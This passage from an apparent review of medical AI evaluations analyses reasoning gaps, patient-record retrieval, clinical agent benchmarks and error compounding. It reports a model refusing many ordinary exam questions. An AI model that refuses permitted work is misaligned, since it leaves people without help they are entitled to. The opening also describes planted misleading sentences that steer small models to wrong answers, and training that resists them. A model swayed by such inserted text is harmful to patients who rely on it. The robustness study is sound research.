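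MedReason, which the team had retrained for the comparison, lost more than half of its accuracy. In 86% of its failures, it copied the planted option. HuatuoGPT-o1 lost less accuracy. The team attributes this to its reinforcement learning, because the accuracy of a version without that stage fell from 51.9% to 32.6%.

O4-mini barely changed. It reasons in hidden text that outside users can't write into, so the planted sentence may have reached it differently than it reached the small models. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lost only four or five points, so the severe failures seem limited to small models.

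According to the abstract, the declines are "especially pronounced" on reasoning-heavy questions. Most models did lose a larger share of their score on these questions, but much of the difference is due to lower starting scores. MedReason, for example, lost fewer points on reasoning questions (24.4) than on knowledge questions (26.8).

Training can also reduce the weakness. When the team added misleading openings to about a quarter of the training examples for another eight-billion-parameter model, its relative loss fell from 19.3% to 4.9%.

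### The gap in French exams

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) provides a second measurement, using 32,603 French exam questions in 41 subjects. Some questions have one correct option, some have several, and some require a short written answer. GPT-4o labelled each question as "understanding" or "reasoning", and a manual check of 858 labels found that 8.4% were wrong.

Scores were 5.12 points lower on reasoning questions, averaged over 14 models, a fine-tuned variant and all three formats. The scores of the strongest models don't support the conclusion that training to reason nearly closed the gap, although the reasoning models lost only about 2 points on multiple choice, compared with 5.5 for the others.

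| Points lost on reasoning questions | One correct option | Several correct options | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning model) | 4.1 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Average of 7 reasoning models | 2.2 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Average of the other models | 5.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 |

The average for reasoning models is low because it includes small models that could hardly answer anything. FineMedLM-o1, for example, scored 3.99% on understanding questions and 3.55% on reasoning questions with one correct option, where random guessing gets about 19%. Scores this low on both types of question can't show a gap between them. Several of these models were still reasoning when they hit the limit on output length, so they never gave an answer. The selection of questions also lowered their scores, because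 Bazoge kept a multiple-choice question only if three small models had all got it wrong, and similar small models are likely to miss the same questions.

Among the four strong models, training to reason seems to help. O3 lost less than half as many points as GPT-4o on questions with one correct option, though it is also a newer model. O3 still lost 8.3 points on written answers, but these points are not a share of questions, because another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated each answer from 1 to 10. The reference answers to the reasoning questions are also longer, averaging 40 words against 25 for the understanding questions, so there is more to get wrong.

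All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the answer key contains errors. A medical expert who reviewed 150 of the test questions found nine wrong and seven out of date.

### Is it the steps, the facts or the length?

Reasoning questions differ from recall questions in more than the number of steps. Among the French questions with one correct option, 83% of the reasoning questions include a patient's story, compared with 19% of the understanding questions. In the study by Thapa and colleagues, a simple program given only a question's word count labelled it correctly 72% of the time. A model that handles long texts poorly would therefore show a "reasoning gap" even if it combined facts perfectly.

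Models can have more trouble with rare facts than with extra reasoning steps. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models in September 2026 on MedQA, which consists of patient cases, and on MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams that mostly tests single facts. All 14 models did worse on MedMCQA, although it should be easier if steps were the main difficulty. The best score was 83.8%, against 94.7% on MedQA. Faulty questions explain some of this gap, because all twelve of the study's main models got the same 48 of the 1,000 MedMCQA questions wrong, and some of those questions have garbled options.

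The most direct attempt to separate knowledge from reasoning comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*. They rated exam questions on how much knowledge and how much reasoning each demands. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, had these accuracies before any medical training:

| | Low reasoning demand | High reasoning demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge demand | 72.5% | 73.0% |
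| High knowledge demand | 58.1% | 44.0% |

Having to reason did not lower this model's score when the facts were easy, but lowered it by 14 points when they were hard. After training on patient cases, the drops were about 8 points with easy facts and 18 with hard ones. The p² estimate predicts a pattern like this, with larger losses where the model knows fewer of the facts. Fan and colleagues attributed about 70% of the errors to gaps in knowledge and roughly 15% to failures of reasoning.

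The number of steps probably does matter, but mainly because each added step may require another fact that the model doesn't know. The evidence is thin because, judging by the percentages, only about 63 questions required little knowledge but a lot of reasoning. Larger models may also behave differently.

A better experiment would also test the model separately on each fact needed to answer a reasoning question, to distinguish missing facts from failures to combine them. Adding an irrelevant patient story to single-fact questions would show how much length alone lowers accuracy. None of these exam studies did either.

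### The same questions without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave twelve models the same questions with the options removed, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without options, dropped from about 90% to about 66%.

Part of this fall comes from questions that can't be answered without their options, such as the MedMCQA question "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". But accuracy also fell by nearly 30 points on MedBullets, a set of exam-preparation cases that mostly make sense without options. A language model graded the written answers, and the outside check on its grading was limited to a veterinarian, who reviewed 50 of the grades and agreed with 49.

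Memorization may also raise scores. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer options alone. On average, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. They may have seen those questions in training, or easy questions may be easier to reconstruct. Either way, most of the multiple-choice score comes from questions the models couldn't reconstruct.

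### Where the newest models stand

The scores below for MedQA and for MedXpertQA's text questions, which offer up to ten options, are from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026). Those for MedBullets, MedMCQA and PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) are from Nananukul and Kejriwal. MedEvalArena, a set of 300 questions written by models, is from *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026). The score for MedXpertQA's image questions is from a leaderboard run by Mercor, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

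| Question set | Highest score | Date of test | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 96.0% (GPT-5) | July 2026 | Yes |
| MedBullets | 89.1% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | September 2026 | Nearly |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% (Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) | September 2026 | No; experts score 90% |
| PubMedQA | 81.6% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) | September 2026 | Probably; GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023 |
| MedEvalArena | 91.7% | November 2025 | Nearly; the six models are too close to rank |
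| MedXpertQA, text | 57.7% (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 | No |
| MedXpertQA, images | 83.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | Second half of 2026 | Not on new questions |

MedXpertQA's text questions leave the most room for improvement, and about three-quarters of them are labeled as reasoning questions. Fable 5 scored 57.7%, which understates its ability because it refused 12.4% of the questions. It scored 66.1% on those it answered. Okonkwo and colleagues also tested it without extended thinking, so it might score higher with it. They conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models wherever it answers, but they compare its score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all the questions. On these text questions, Fable 5 still leads GPT-5 by 57.7% to 54.6% when refusals count as failures.

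On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions, and all three other models correctly answered most of the questions it missed. A refusal is safer for a patient than a wrong drug, but an unsupervised system would need somewhere to send the cases it refused.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of 30 benchmarks and describes one of them, MedXpertQA, as largely unsolved. The 61 models in the suite's May 2026 results averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, but many of them are small, so the average is a poor guide to how well the best models do. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the suite's automatically checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 led its open-ended ones. The ranking uses win rates, which measure how often a model beats the others, not how often it is right.

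Six leading models from late 2025 scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on MedEvalArena, even though Prem and colleagues had asked for "extremely difficult" questions. The scores are high partly because the same six models wrote and vetted the questions. Prem and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the six models judged it sound after seeing the intended answer, which removed many questions on which the models would have disagreed with the key.

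GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are too new for most of these tests. GPT-6 Astra was included in *KlinikeBench* (2026), a September test of 333 clinical tasks that covers more than whether the diagnosis is right. Across four measures, GPT-6 Astra scored from 24.3% to 88.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 28.8% to 90.7%, so scores varied far more between measures than between the two models.

High scores on public questions may not carry over to new ones. Mercor wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA's image set and kept them private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the original set and 64.7% on the new one, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 83.5% and 62.7%. The new questions may be harder. If they are not, the public scores overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar cases by about 15 to 21 percentage points.

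## What happens when the facts must be found in a patient's record?

An exam question usually gives every relevant finding in one paragraph, while a hospital patient's electronic health record may hold hundreds of notes, letters and test results. For the pregnant woman with pneumonia, the only account of her penicillin reaction might be in a discharge letter from six years ago, and a model would have to find that letter to rule out amoxicillin.

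Models do worse on questions about a patient's record when the answer depends on several facts rather than one, as they do on exams. But the study that measures this most directly probably overstates how much of the drop is due to poor reasoning, because its models saw only a small part of each record.

### The MedAlign questions

The study takes its questions from *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), a dataset made at Stanford. Fifteen clinicians wrote instructions for an imagined AI assistant that could read patients' records. Of the 983 instructions kept for the dataset, 667 were requests to find or summarise something, and only 33 were requests for help with a diagnosis. The clinicians wrote them without a particular patient in mind, so a search program matched instructions to real records afterwards. For 303 instructions, a clinician then read the record and wrote a reference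 answer.

Clinicians also marked several models' answers. GPT-4 was right 51.8% of the time when it saw about 2,000 tokens of the record (a token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than a word). It was right 60.1% of the time with 32,000 tokens and 65.0% when it worked through the whole record in chunks. More than 80% of the records are longer than 32,000 tokens.

### Accuracy from one hop to four

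Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, sorted 301 MedAlign questions by the number of hops they require.

| Hops | What the question needs | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fact from the record | What is the patient allergic to? | 111 |
| 2 | Two facts, or one value and a threshold | Was the white-cell count high on admission? | 46 |
| 3 | Three steps, such as finding a fact, applying a guideline and drawing a conclusion | Does this patient qualify for extra breast cancer screening? | 42 |
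| 4 | Material from four or more places or dates | Summarise all the specialist consultations and flag advice still outstanding. | 102 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned these levels before any model answered the questions. Three physicians separately labelled 50 of the questions, and Basu reports that their majority vote matched Claude's label on 47. This is hard to reconcile with a later analysis in the same paper, which uses only the 37 questions that had a clear majority. GPT-4o agreed with Claude on just 60% of the 50. The physicians disagreed mostly about whether a question took two hops or three, so the comparison between one hop and four is the most reliable.

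Each model received a record, a question and an instruction to answer concisely. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the answer agreed with the clinician's. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Odds ratio per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 0.72 |
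| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 34.2 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 0.70 |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. GPT-5.4 scored 37.8% at one hop, or about 61 right answers for every 100 wrong ones. Its odds ratio of 0.80 means that each extra hop multiplies the odds by 0.80, so the 61 falls to about 49 at two hops, 39 at three and 31 at four. Thirty-one right answers per 100 wrong ones is an accuracy of 24%, close to the 23.5% that GPT-5.4 actually scored at four hops. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.66 to 0.98, and a ratio of 1 would mean that hops made no difference, so the effect could be very small.

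The decline is also much gentler than it would be if each hop were an independent lookup. A model that finds 37.8% of single facts would then find two facts 14% of the time and four facts 2% of the time. Something other than the number of hops must affect whether many of these questions can be answered, most likely whether the text contained the answer at all.

### Most wrong answers are omissions

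The judge also classified each wrong answer as an omission (a refusal or an answer that fails to address the question), a hallucination (invented facts), or a reasoning error (the right facts but the wrong conclusion). Omissions rose from 52.3% of Claude's answers at one hop to 72.5% at four, while hallucinations fell from 12.6% to 5.9%.

Reasoning errors therefore account for only about 4% of answers at both the lowest and highest hop counts. The share was 19.0% at three hops, but that is only eight of 42 answers. The paper's title attributes the failures to reasoning depth, yet Claude had the right facts and drew the wrong conclusion in only about four of the 102 four-hop answers. This doesn't settle the cause, because a model that can't combine its facts might give up, and the judge would then record an omission, just as it would if the model had never seen the facts.

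### How much of the record did the models see?

Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, or 1,600 to 2,000 tokens, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts up to 200,000 tokens. This removed text from about 95% of the records. If the records' lengths are typical of MedAlign, the models received about 6% or less of most records. The missing text would easily explain why Claude answered fewer than a third of the one-hop questions correctly, even though these only ask for things like a list of allergies.

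In reply, Basu first checks what remained in the shortened records. At least one of the longer words in the clinician's answer appeared in the shortened record for 79.3% of one-hop questions and for 93% to 95% of the others. Basu concludes that shortening the records did not put the harder questions at a disadvantage. But a test that requires only one matching word is very easy to pass, especially when the reference answer is long. When the test required 30% of the words to match, only 44.1% of one-hop questions and 39.2% of four-hop questions passed.

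Even with equal coverage, the cut could produce a decline from one hop to four in a model that reasoned perfectly. If each fact has an even chance of surviving the cut, a question that needs one fact is answerable half the time, but one that needs four is answerable only 6% of the time.

The second reply is stronger. Basu repeated the test with 32,000 characters of each record, reasoning that more text should make the decline shallower if missing text had caused it. Claude's accuracy instead fell more steeply than before, from 30.6% at one hop to 19.6%, 14.3% and 14.7% at two, three and four. This counts against the simplest form of the objection. However, 32,000 characters is still no more than about a quarter of most MedAlign records, and one-hop accuracy did not change. The extra text apparently contained few of the missing answers and may only have made the relevant facts harder to find.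 A run with complete records would be a much better test.

### Summaries and strict marking

The question types also differ between levels. Of the one-hop questions, 97% ask for a fact, while 80 of the 102 four-hop questions ask the model to write something, usually a summary. A summary can disagree with the reference answer in many more places than an allergy list can.

The marking was strict. Two physicians marked the same 100 answers, and the lenient one accepted 26%, the strict one 13%, and the automated judge 14%. In one case, the model gave only one of five recommendations for cancer screening, and only the lenient physician accepted the answer. Most of the disagreements involved partial answers to questions with long reference answers, so strict marking probably lowers four-hop scores the most.

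The older MedAlign results also suggest that scores depend on how answers are marked. GPT-4 got 51.8% right in 2023 with about 2,000 tokens of the record, while the much newer GPT-5.4 got 30.2% right in Basu's test with a similar amount. GPT-5.4 is surely not worse at this task, so the difference more likely comes from the marking or from which part of the record each study kept.

When Basu adjusted statistically for question type, the odds ratio for Claude went from 0.72 to 0.57, a stronger effect. But the adjustment can do little to separate the effects of question type and number of hops, because the two overlap almost completely. Comparison questions are more informative because they occur at three hop levels. Claude answered 8 of 16 correctly at two hops, 8 of 30 at three and 4 of 20 at four. This is the study's best evidence that the number of hops itself matters, though the numbers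 are small and some of the two-hop comparisons are yes-or-no questions, which a model could get right half the time by guessing.

### Extended thinking and retrieval in Basu's study

Extended thinking, which lets the model write out reasoning before it answers, raised Claude's overall accuracy by two points, but accuracy fell no less steeply as the number of hops grew. Basu connects this to theoretical work on the limits of transformers, the design behind most language models. But Claude used very little of the 3,000 tokens it was allowed, averaging 70 at one hop and 136 at four, or roughly 50 to 100 words. Basu correctly notes that the model didn't run out of tokens, but such short reasoning is weak evidence of what longer reasoning could do.

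Three further tests tried to get more reasoning out of the models:

- A budget of 16,000 tokens raised the averages only to between 83 and 190. Another 122 questions hit a 30-minute time limit and dropped out, possibly including those on which Claude thought longest.
- A prompt that required four written steps lowered Claude's accuracy to 19.3%. Hallucinations almost disappeared, falling from 9.6% to 0.3%, but omissions rose from 58.8% to 76.1%.
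- OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, wrote 739 tokens on average at one hop and 1,431 at four. Its accuracy still fell from 36.9% to 18.6%.

The o4-mini run is the fairest of these because the model did reason at some length. More reasoning didn't fix its poor performance on the harder questions, but o4-mini was also working from shortened records, and reasoning can't recover the contents of a letter that was left out.

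For retrieval, Basu added the five 200-character passages that best matched each question. Searching by meaning raised Claude's accuracy from 30.6% to 40.5% on one-hop questions but only from 17.6% to 20.6% on four-hop questions. Searching by keyword left one-hop accuracy about the same and raised four-hop accuracy to 22.5%. Accuracy was still lower on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions, which Basu takes as a sign that the bottleneck is reasoning. A simpler explanation is that five short passages can include an allergy but not every specialist consultation.

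### Longer records and partial credit

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check. It also uses Stanford records but gives the models far more of them. Its benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions about 68 patients, half of whom had 400 or more notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and physicians reviewed them. Of the 508 questions, 276 are single-hop and 232 require combining information from different visits. The main score is fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer, so a partial answer earns partial credit.

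When the models received as many recent notes as would fit, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 78% of the facts and GPT-5.4 recalled 72%. Averaged over the models, recall was 12 points lower on multi-hop questions. This gap was 13 or 14 points when a search program chose the passages, and 20 points when the model ran its own searches. The gap therefore remains with longer records and more lenient grading, but baseline recall was much higher than in Basu's study.

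Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. Physicians reviewed alternative readings of 100 questions and found at least one other valid reading for 87 of them. Scoring each answer against the reading that suited it best raised recall by 12 points, the same size as the gap. Cahoon and colleagues don't report whether this scoring raises recall more on multi-hop questions, although questions about a long history probably leave more room for interpretation.

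Here too, the models' main failure was leaving out facts. In a sample of answers, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts they stated. One question was about a patient's history of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attacks in December 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when a blood test for the disease was normal. A doctor who read that answer might be too quick to suspect pancreatitis again.

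Basu considers omissions safer than invented facts because they can prompt a clinician to check the chart. Cahoon and colleagues argue that omissions may be more dangerous because the answer still looks complete. Both can be right, since a refusal to answer is easier to notice than an answer that leaves out a hospital admission. The incomplete answer is the greater worry in unsupervised use, because no clinician would be there to catch the omission.

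Models may find it easier to locate the relevant parts of a patient's record than to summarise them. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) tested ten models on invented patients whose records they built from exam questions. When each model picked the five sections most relevant to a diagnosis, at least 74% of its picks were relevant. The best summaries scored only 0.55 out of 1 for covering the key findings without adding others. But physicians averaged 0.05 on the same measure, so it evidently rewards exhaustive lists that no doctor would write. The models' low score is therefore poor evidence that they can't summarise.

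### Knowing a guideline and applying it

A model may find a test result and know the relevant guideline without connecting the two. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models three kinds of task, all in Chinese:

- On 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend, the models scored 97.5% to 99.7%.
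- On 852 short cases that stated the clinical question and supplied the values needed, they earned 29.2% to 65.8% of the marks.
- On 365 real laboratory reports that didn't say what the problem was, they earned 18.2% to 44.7%.

The drop is large, but the tasks differ in format as well as difficulty. The guideline questions were multiple choice, while the other tasks required free-text answers that covered a physician's list of points. Longer answers also scored higher, by about six percentage points per 1,000 characters.

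The marks for separate stages of the laboratory task are more useful. On average, the models earned 77.0% of the marks for spotting the relevant results and 39.2% for calculating scores from them. They earned 16.5% for matching the results to a medical rule, 36.6% for applying a rule to the patient and 16.0% for recommending what to do next. The matching score is misleadingly low because models had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn the marks, and the prompt didn't include that instruction. The missing instruction less easily explains the low marks for calculation and application. Still, no physicians took the test, so nobody knows how many of these points a good doctor would mention unprompted. Serious errors on the physicians' list, such as altering a reported value, were rare.

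*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) attaches statements to 2,015 real hospital admissions. The model must judge separately whether each statement is true in general and whether the patient's record supports it. For example, a statement that a certain class of drug treats acid reflux may be true, but the record doesn't support it if the patient takes omeprazole, which belongs to another class.

Llama-3.3-70B was the most accurate of the 13 open models that Qu and Färber trained on the task, with 73.9% correct. It still treated 21.2% of the true but unsupported statements as if they were in the record, and accepted 21.1% of the false statements that recombined terms from the record. These models are old now, and further training eliminated the second error in two smaller models. The paper's motivating example is a model that can state that metformin, a diabetes drug, is unsafe in severe kidney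 failure but misses this when reading a patient's record. MediEval doesn't test the same fact with and without a patient's record, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Agents that act in the record

Unsupervised use would also require the system to place orders and write notes. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents. An agent chooses an action, receives the result and continues until it ends the task. The 100 tasks, which 11 physicians reviewed, come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The agent works in a copy of a record system loaded with a Stanford patient's altered record, where it can search for data, prescribe drugs, order tests and make referrals. A task takes 27 actions on average.

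In one task, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little hormone reports tiredness and unstable blood pressure. The agent must look up the cause of the disease, the current hydrocortisone dose and recent test results. It must then judge whether the dose is enough, propose a new one, refer the patient to a cardiologist, plan what to do if the new dose doesn't help, and write everything up. Liu and colleagues divide the task into six checkpoints, and the agent completes it only if it passes all of them. In the run they published, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six.

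GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open model, completed 18.7%. Much of the shortfall comes from the all-or-nothing rule, which requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a task. The tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed 89% of checkpoints would complete only about 46% of the tasks if its failures were independent. In *MedHarnessBench* (2026), a later test that includes the same tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 77.7% on intermediate steps but only 33.0% on whole tasks.

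Liu and colleagues call clinical reasoning the main bottleneck because it accounts for 50.4% of failed checkpoints on average, against 12.4% for data retrieval. The share for GPT-5.5 is 42.5%. These shares depend on how many checkpoints of each type there are. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, so reasoning would account for half of the failures even if the agent failed every type at the same rate. It would be fairer to compare the failure rates for each type.

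*PatientFlowSynth* (2026) found, using matched patient charts, that poor retrieval can also hide poor interpretation. An agent that fails to fetch a test result may report that there isn't enough evidence and be right by accident. In that study, guidance helped agents complete more tasks but made them worse at recognising when the evidence really was insufficient.

Most reasoning failures in PhysicianBench were omissions. Liu and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both usually had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. When an action failed, the agent had most often described the correct order in its note but never placed it. A supervising doctor who read the note might notice that the order was missing, but without supervision the patient would not get the test or the drug.

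The agents were also inconsistent. In three attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 57.4% of the tasks but every time on only 28.0%. On nearly three tasks in ten, it completed the work for the same patient in some attempts but not others.

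## Do errors build up over the steps of a case?

Errors build up over a case, if only because each step is another chance to make one. This alone explains much of why agents score lower on whole tasks than on single steps. One mistake may also cause others, which would be more worrying. Few experiments test this directly, and most of them have flaws that probably make the effect look larger than it is.

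### How small error rates add up

The p² estimate for two-step questions extends to cases of any length. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability r, and its mistakes are again unrelated, then:

*Chance that the whole case is right = rᵏ*

A model that is 95% accurate at each step would get all five steps of a case right 77% of the time (0.95⁵ = 0.774). At 99% per step, it would do so 95% of the time.

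| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 97.5% | 95% | 93% | 88% | 78% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The 97.5% row shows how much checking each step could help. If a second model or a clinician catches half the mistakes of a model that gets 95% of steps right, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the share of five-step cases with no errors rises from 77% to 88%. Catching half of the faulty cases at the end would give about the same accuracy, but by then the patient might already have taken the wrong drug.

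Getting 99% of five-step cases right requires about 99.8% accuracy per step, or one mistake in 500 steps. When mistakes are rare, the error rate for a case is roughly the error rate per step times the number of steps, so a 1% error rate over five steps means 0.2% per step.

The formula rᵏ gives close to the worst possible result for a given accuracy per step. With five steps at 95%, at most 25% of cases can contain a mistake, and only if every mistake falls in a different case. If all the mistakes fell in the same few difficult cases, 95% of cases would be entirely right. Real mistakes probably cluster to some extent, so rᵏ tends to slightly underestimate the share of cases without mistakes. It also counts a case as a failure if any step is wrong, although a doctor who first suspects a blood clot may order a scan that shows pneumonia, and the patient comes to no harm.

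### Aggregation and propagation

A case counts as wrong if any answer in it is wrong, so longer cases fail more often. This effect is aggregation, and it would occur even if each question were about a different patient. Error propagation occurs only if a wrong answer at one step makes the model more likely to get later steps wrong.

Case-level accuracy can't show whether early mistakes cause later ones, because a case counts as wrong after the first mistake, however many follow. To find out, researchers have to run a later step twice, once with the correct answers to the earlier steps in the model's input and once with the model's own answers. If the model does worse with its own answers, its earlier mistakes are probably causing some of the later ones.

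This comparison is unreliable if the two runs differ in anything besides the earlier answers. A model should score about the same on the first step in both runs, because no answers come before it. If it doesn't, the runs must differ in some other way. The correct earlier answers may also give away the later ones. For example, telling a model that specialists suspect pneumonia removes its earlier mistake but also supplies most of the diagnosis.

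### Question scores and case scores on a licensing exam

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) measured the difference between question scores and case scores, using 189 cases with 473 multiple-choice questions from the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination. Each case describes a patient and asks two to four questions, for example about the diagnosis and then the treatment. A physician judged that 156 of the cases contain questions that depend on earlier ones.

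| Model | Questions right | Cases right | Cases expected if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The last column gives the case scores predicted by applying rᵏ separately to the cases with two, three and four questions. The actual scores are close to these predictions. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded its predicted score by the most, about six cases. This could be due to chance or to its mistakes clustering in hard cases.

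This match is unsurprising given the study's design. Cha and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so a model that had misdiagnosed a patient had no record of its answer when it was asked about treatment. It might make the same misdiagnosis again, but the earlier answer couldn't affect the later one. The study therefore measures aggregation, as Cha and colleagues more or less concede in their limitations section.

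The same arithmetic explains two other findings. The gap between question and case scores grew with the number of questions in a case, from 10.9 points with two questions to 23.5 with three for GPT-4o. The gap also shrank as models got larger, from 26.3 points for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 13.5 for the version with 32 billion parameters. The larger versions have a smaller gap because they make fewer mistakes, not because they are better at preserving their performance over a whole case, as Cha and colleagues suggest. The smallest version answered 74.4% of the questions correctly. Unrelated mistakes at that rate would leave it with about 48.4% of the cases correct, and it got 48.1%.

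A doctor who answered 89.9% of these questions correctly, and whose mistakes were unrelated to each other, would also get only about 77% of the cases right. The study included no doctors, so it can't show whether the models' case scores are unusually low. The case score is still worth knowing, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one wrong answer for 38 of the 189 patients, but it isn't evidence that the model becomes less accurate partway through a case. All four models came out between May 2024 and June 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

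### ASCENT: o3-mini with its own earlier impressions

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, did compare correct earlier answers with a model's own. They divided MedQA cases into steps that follow the sections of a patient's record, from the main complaint through the history and physical examination to the test results. At each step after the complaint, physicians wrote or corrected an "impression", meaning the disorders a doctor should suspect at that point. In one example, a 29-year-old woman has extreme fatigue and joint pain, and the first impression is an autoimmune disease. After blood tests show certain antibodies and slow clotting, the impression becomes antiphospholipid syndrome, a disorder that causes clots and miscarriages.

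In the standard run, the model receives the findings so far and the physicians' earlier impressions, and must produce the next impression. In the other run, which Choi and colleagues call a rollout, the model receives its own earlier impressions instead of the physicians'. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's suggestions that are right with the share of the physicians' impressions that the model produced, and has a maximum of 1. The table gives the results for o3-mini.

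| Step | With physicians' earlier impressions | With its own earlier impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| All steps | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Error propagation, which Choi and colleagues conclude is a fundamental obstacle to clinical use, can't explain the fall at step 1. Only the patient's complaint comes before that step, and ASCENT has no impression for the complaint. O3-mini therefore had the same information at step 1 in both runs and should have scored about 0.66 each time. Choi and colleagues don't explain why it scored 0.14 in the rollout. Perhaps the two runs used different prompts, or the scoring program couldn't read some of the rollout answers.

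Whatever lowered the score at step 1 probably lowered the later scores too. O3-mini kept 21% of its standard score at step 1. If it had kept the same share later on, it would have scored about 0.16 at step 2 and 0.17 at step 3. The actual scores were lower, at 0.10 and 0.03, so some errors may have carried forward, but this would explain only a small part of the overall fall from 0.72 to 0.10.

The paper also reports that o3-mini went wrong in 275 of 305 cases and never recovered in any of them. These 305 items are steps within patients' cases, since Choi and colleagues set aside only a tenth of their 1,238 exam questions for testing, which is about 124 patients. A model has no chance to recover from a mistake at a patient's last step, so finding no recoveries among steps means much less than finding none among patients.

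Another experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that wrong impressions have only a small effect on o3-mini. On a subset of 75 cases, they replaced the physicians' most recent impression with a faulty one. An unrelated diagnosis lowered o3-mini's F1 from 0.67 to 0.65, and the most harmful change, an impression that was too specific, lowered it to 0.62. A model's own mistakes may mislead it more than planted ones, because they are more plausible and can appear in every earlier impression instead of only the latest. Even so, it is hard to reconcile a loss of 0.05 with a drop to 0.10.

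The other model in the rollout was a version of Qwen2.5-32B that the team had trained on ASCENT. Its F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.01. In the experiment with planted impressions, it scored 0.63 after an unrelated diagnosis but 0.15 after one that was too broad. The earlier impressions in its training examples were always right, so it may have relied on them too heavily and repeated the broad label, which counts as wrong.

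*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports a similar experiment that planted errors in written chains of reasoning. Irrelevant steps, or steps from another question, lowered the chain's quality score by 27% to 51%, more than single factual errors did. However, the score rates the chain itself, so irrelevant steps lower it even if the final answer stays the same.

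GPT-5.2 was tested only in ASCENT's standard run, where its F1 was 0.53, well below o3-mini's. It found 65% of the physicians' impressions but also suggested many disorders that didn't match. The scoring counts a specific lung disease as wrong if the physicians wrote "respiratory disorder", so a low F1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model often misdiagnoses.

### VeriDx: specialists' answers in place of the model's

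Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, tested newer models on 188 difficult cases from real patients with lung disease. Each case has three stages:

1. The model reads how the patient first presented, lists the diagnoses it suspects and orders tests.
2. It receives results only for the tests it ordered, then updates its list and orders more tests.
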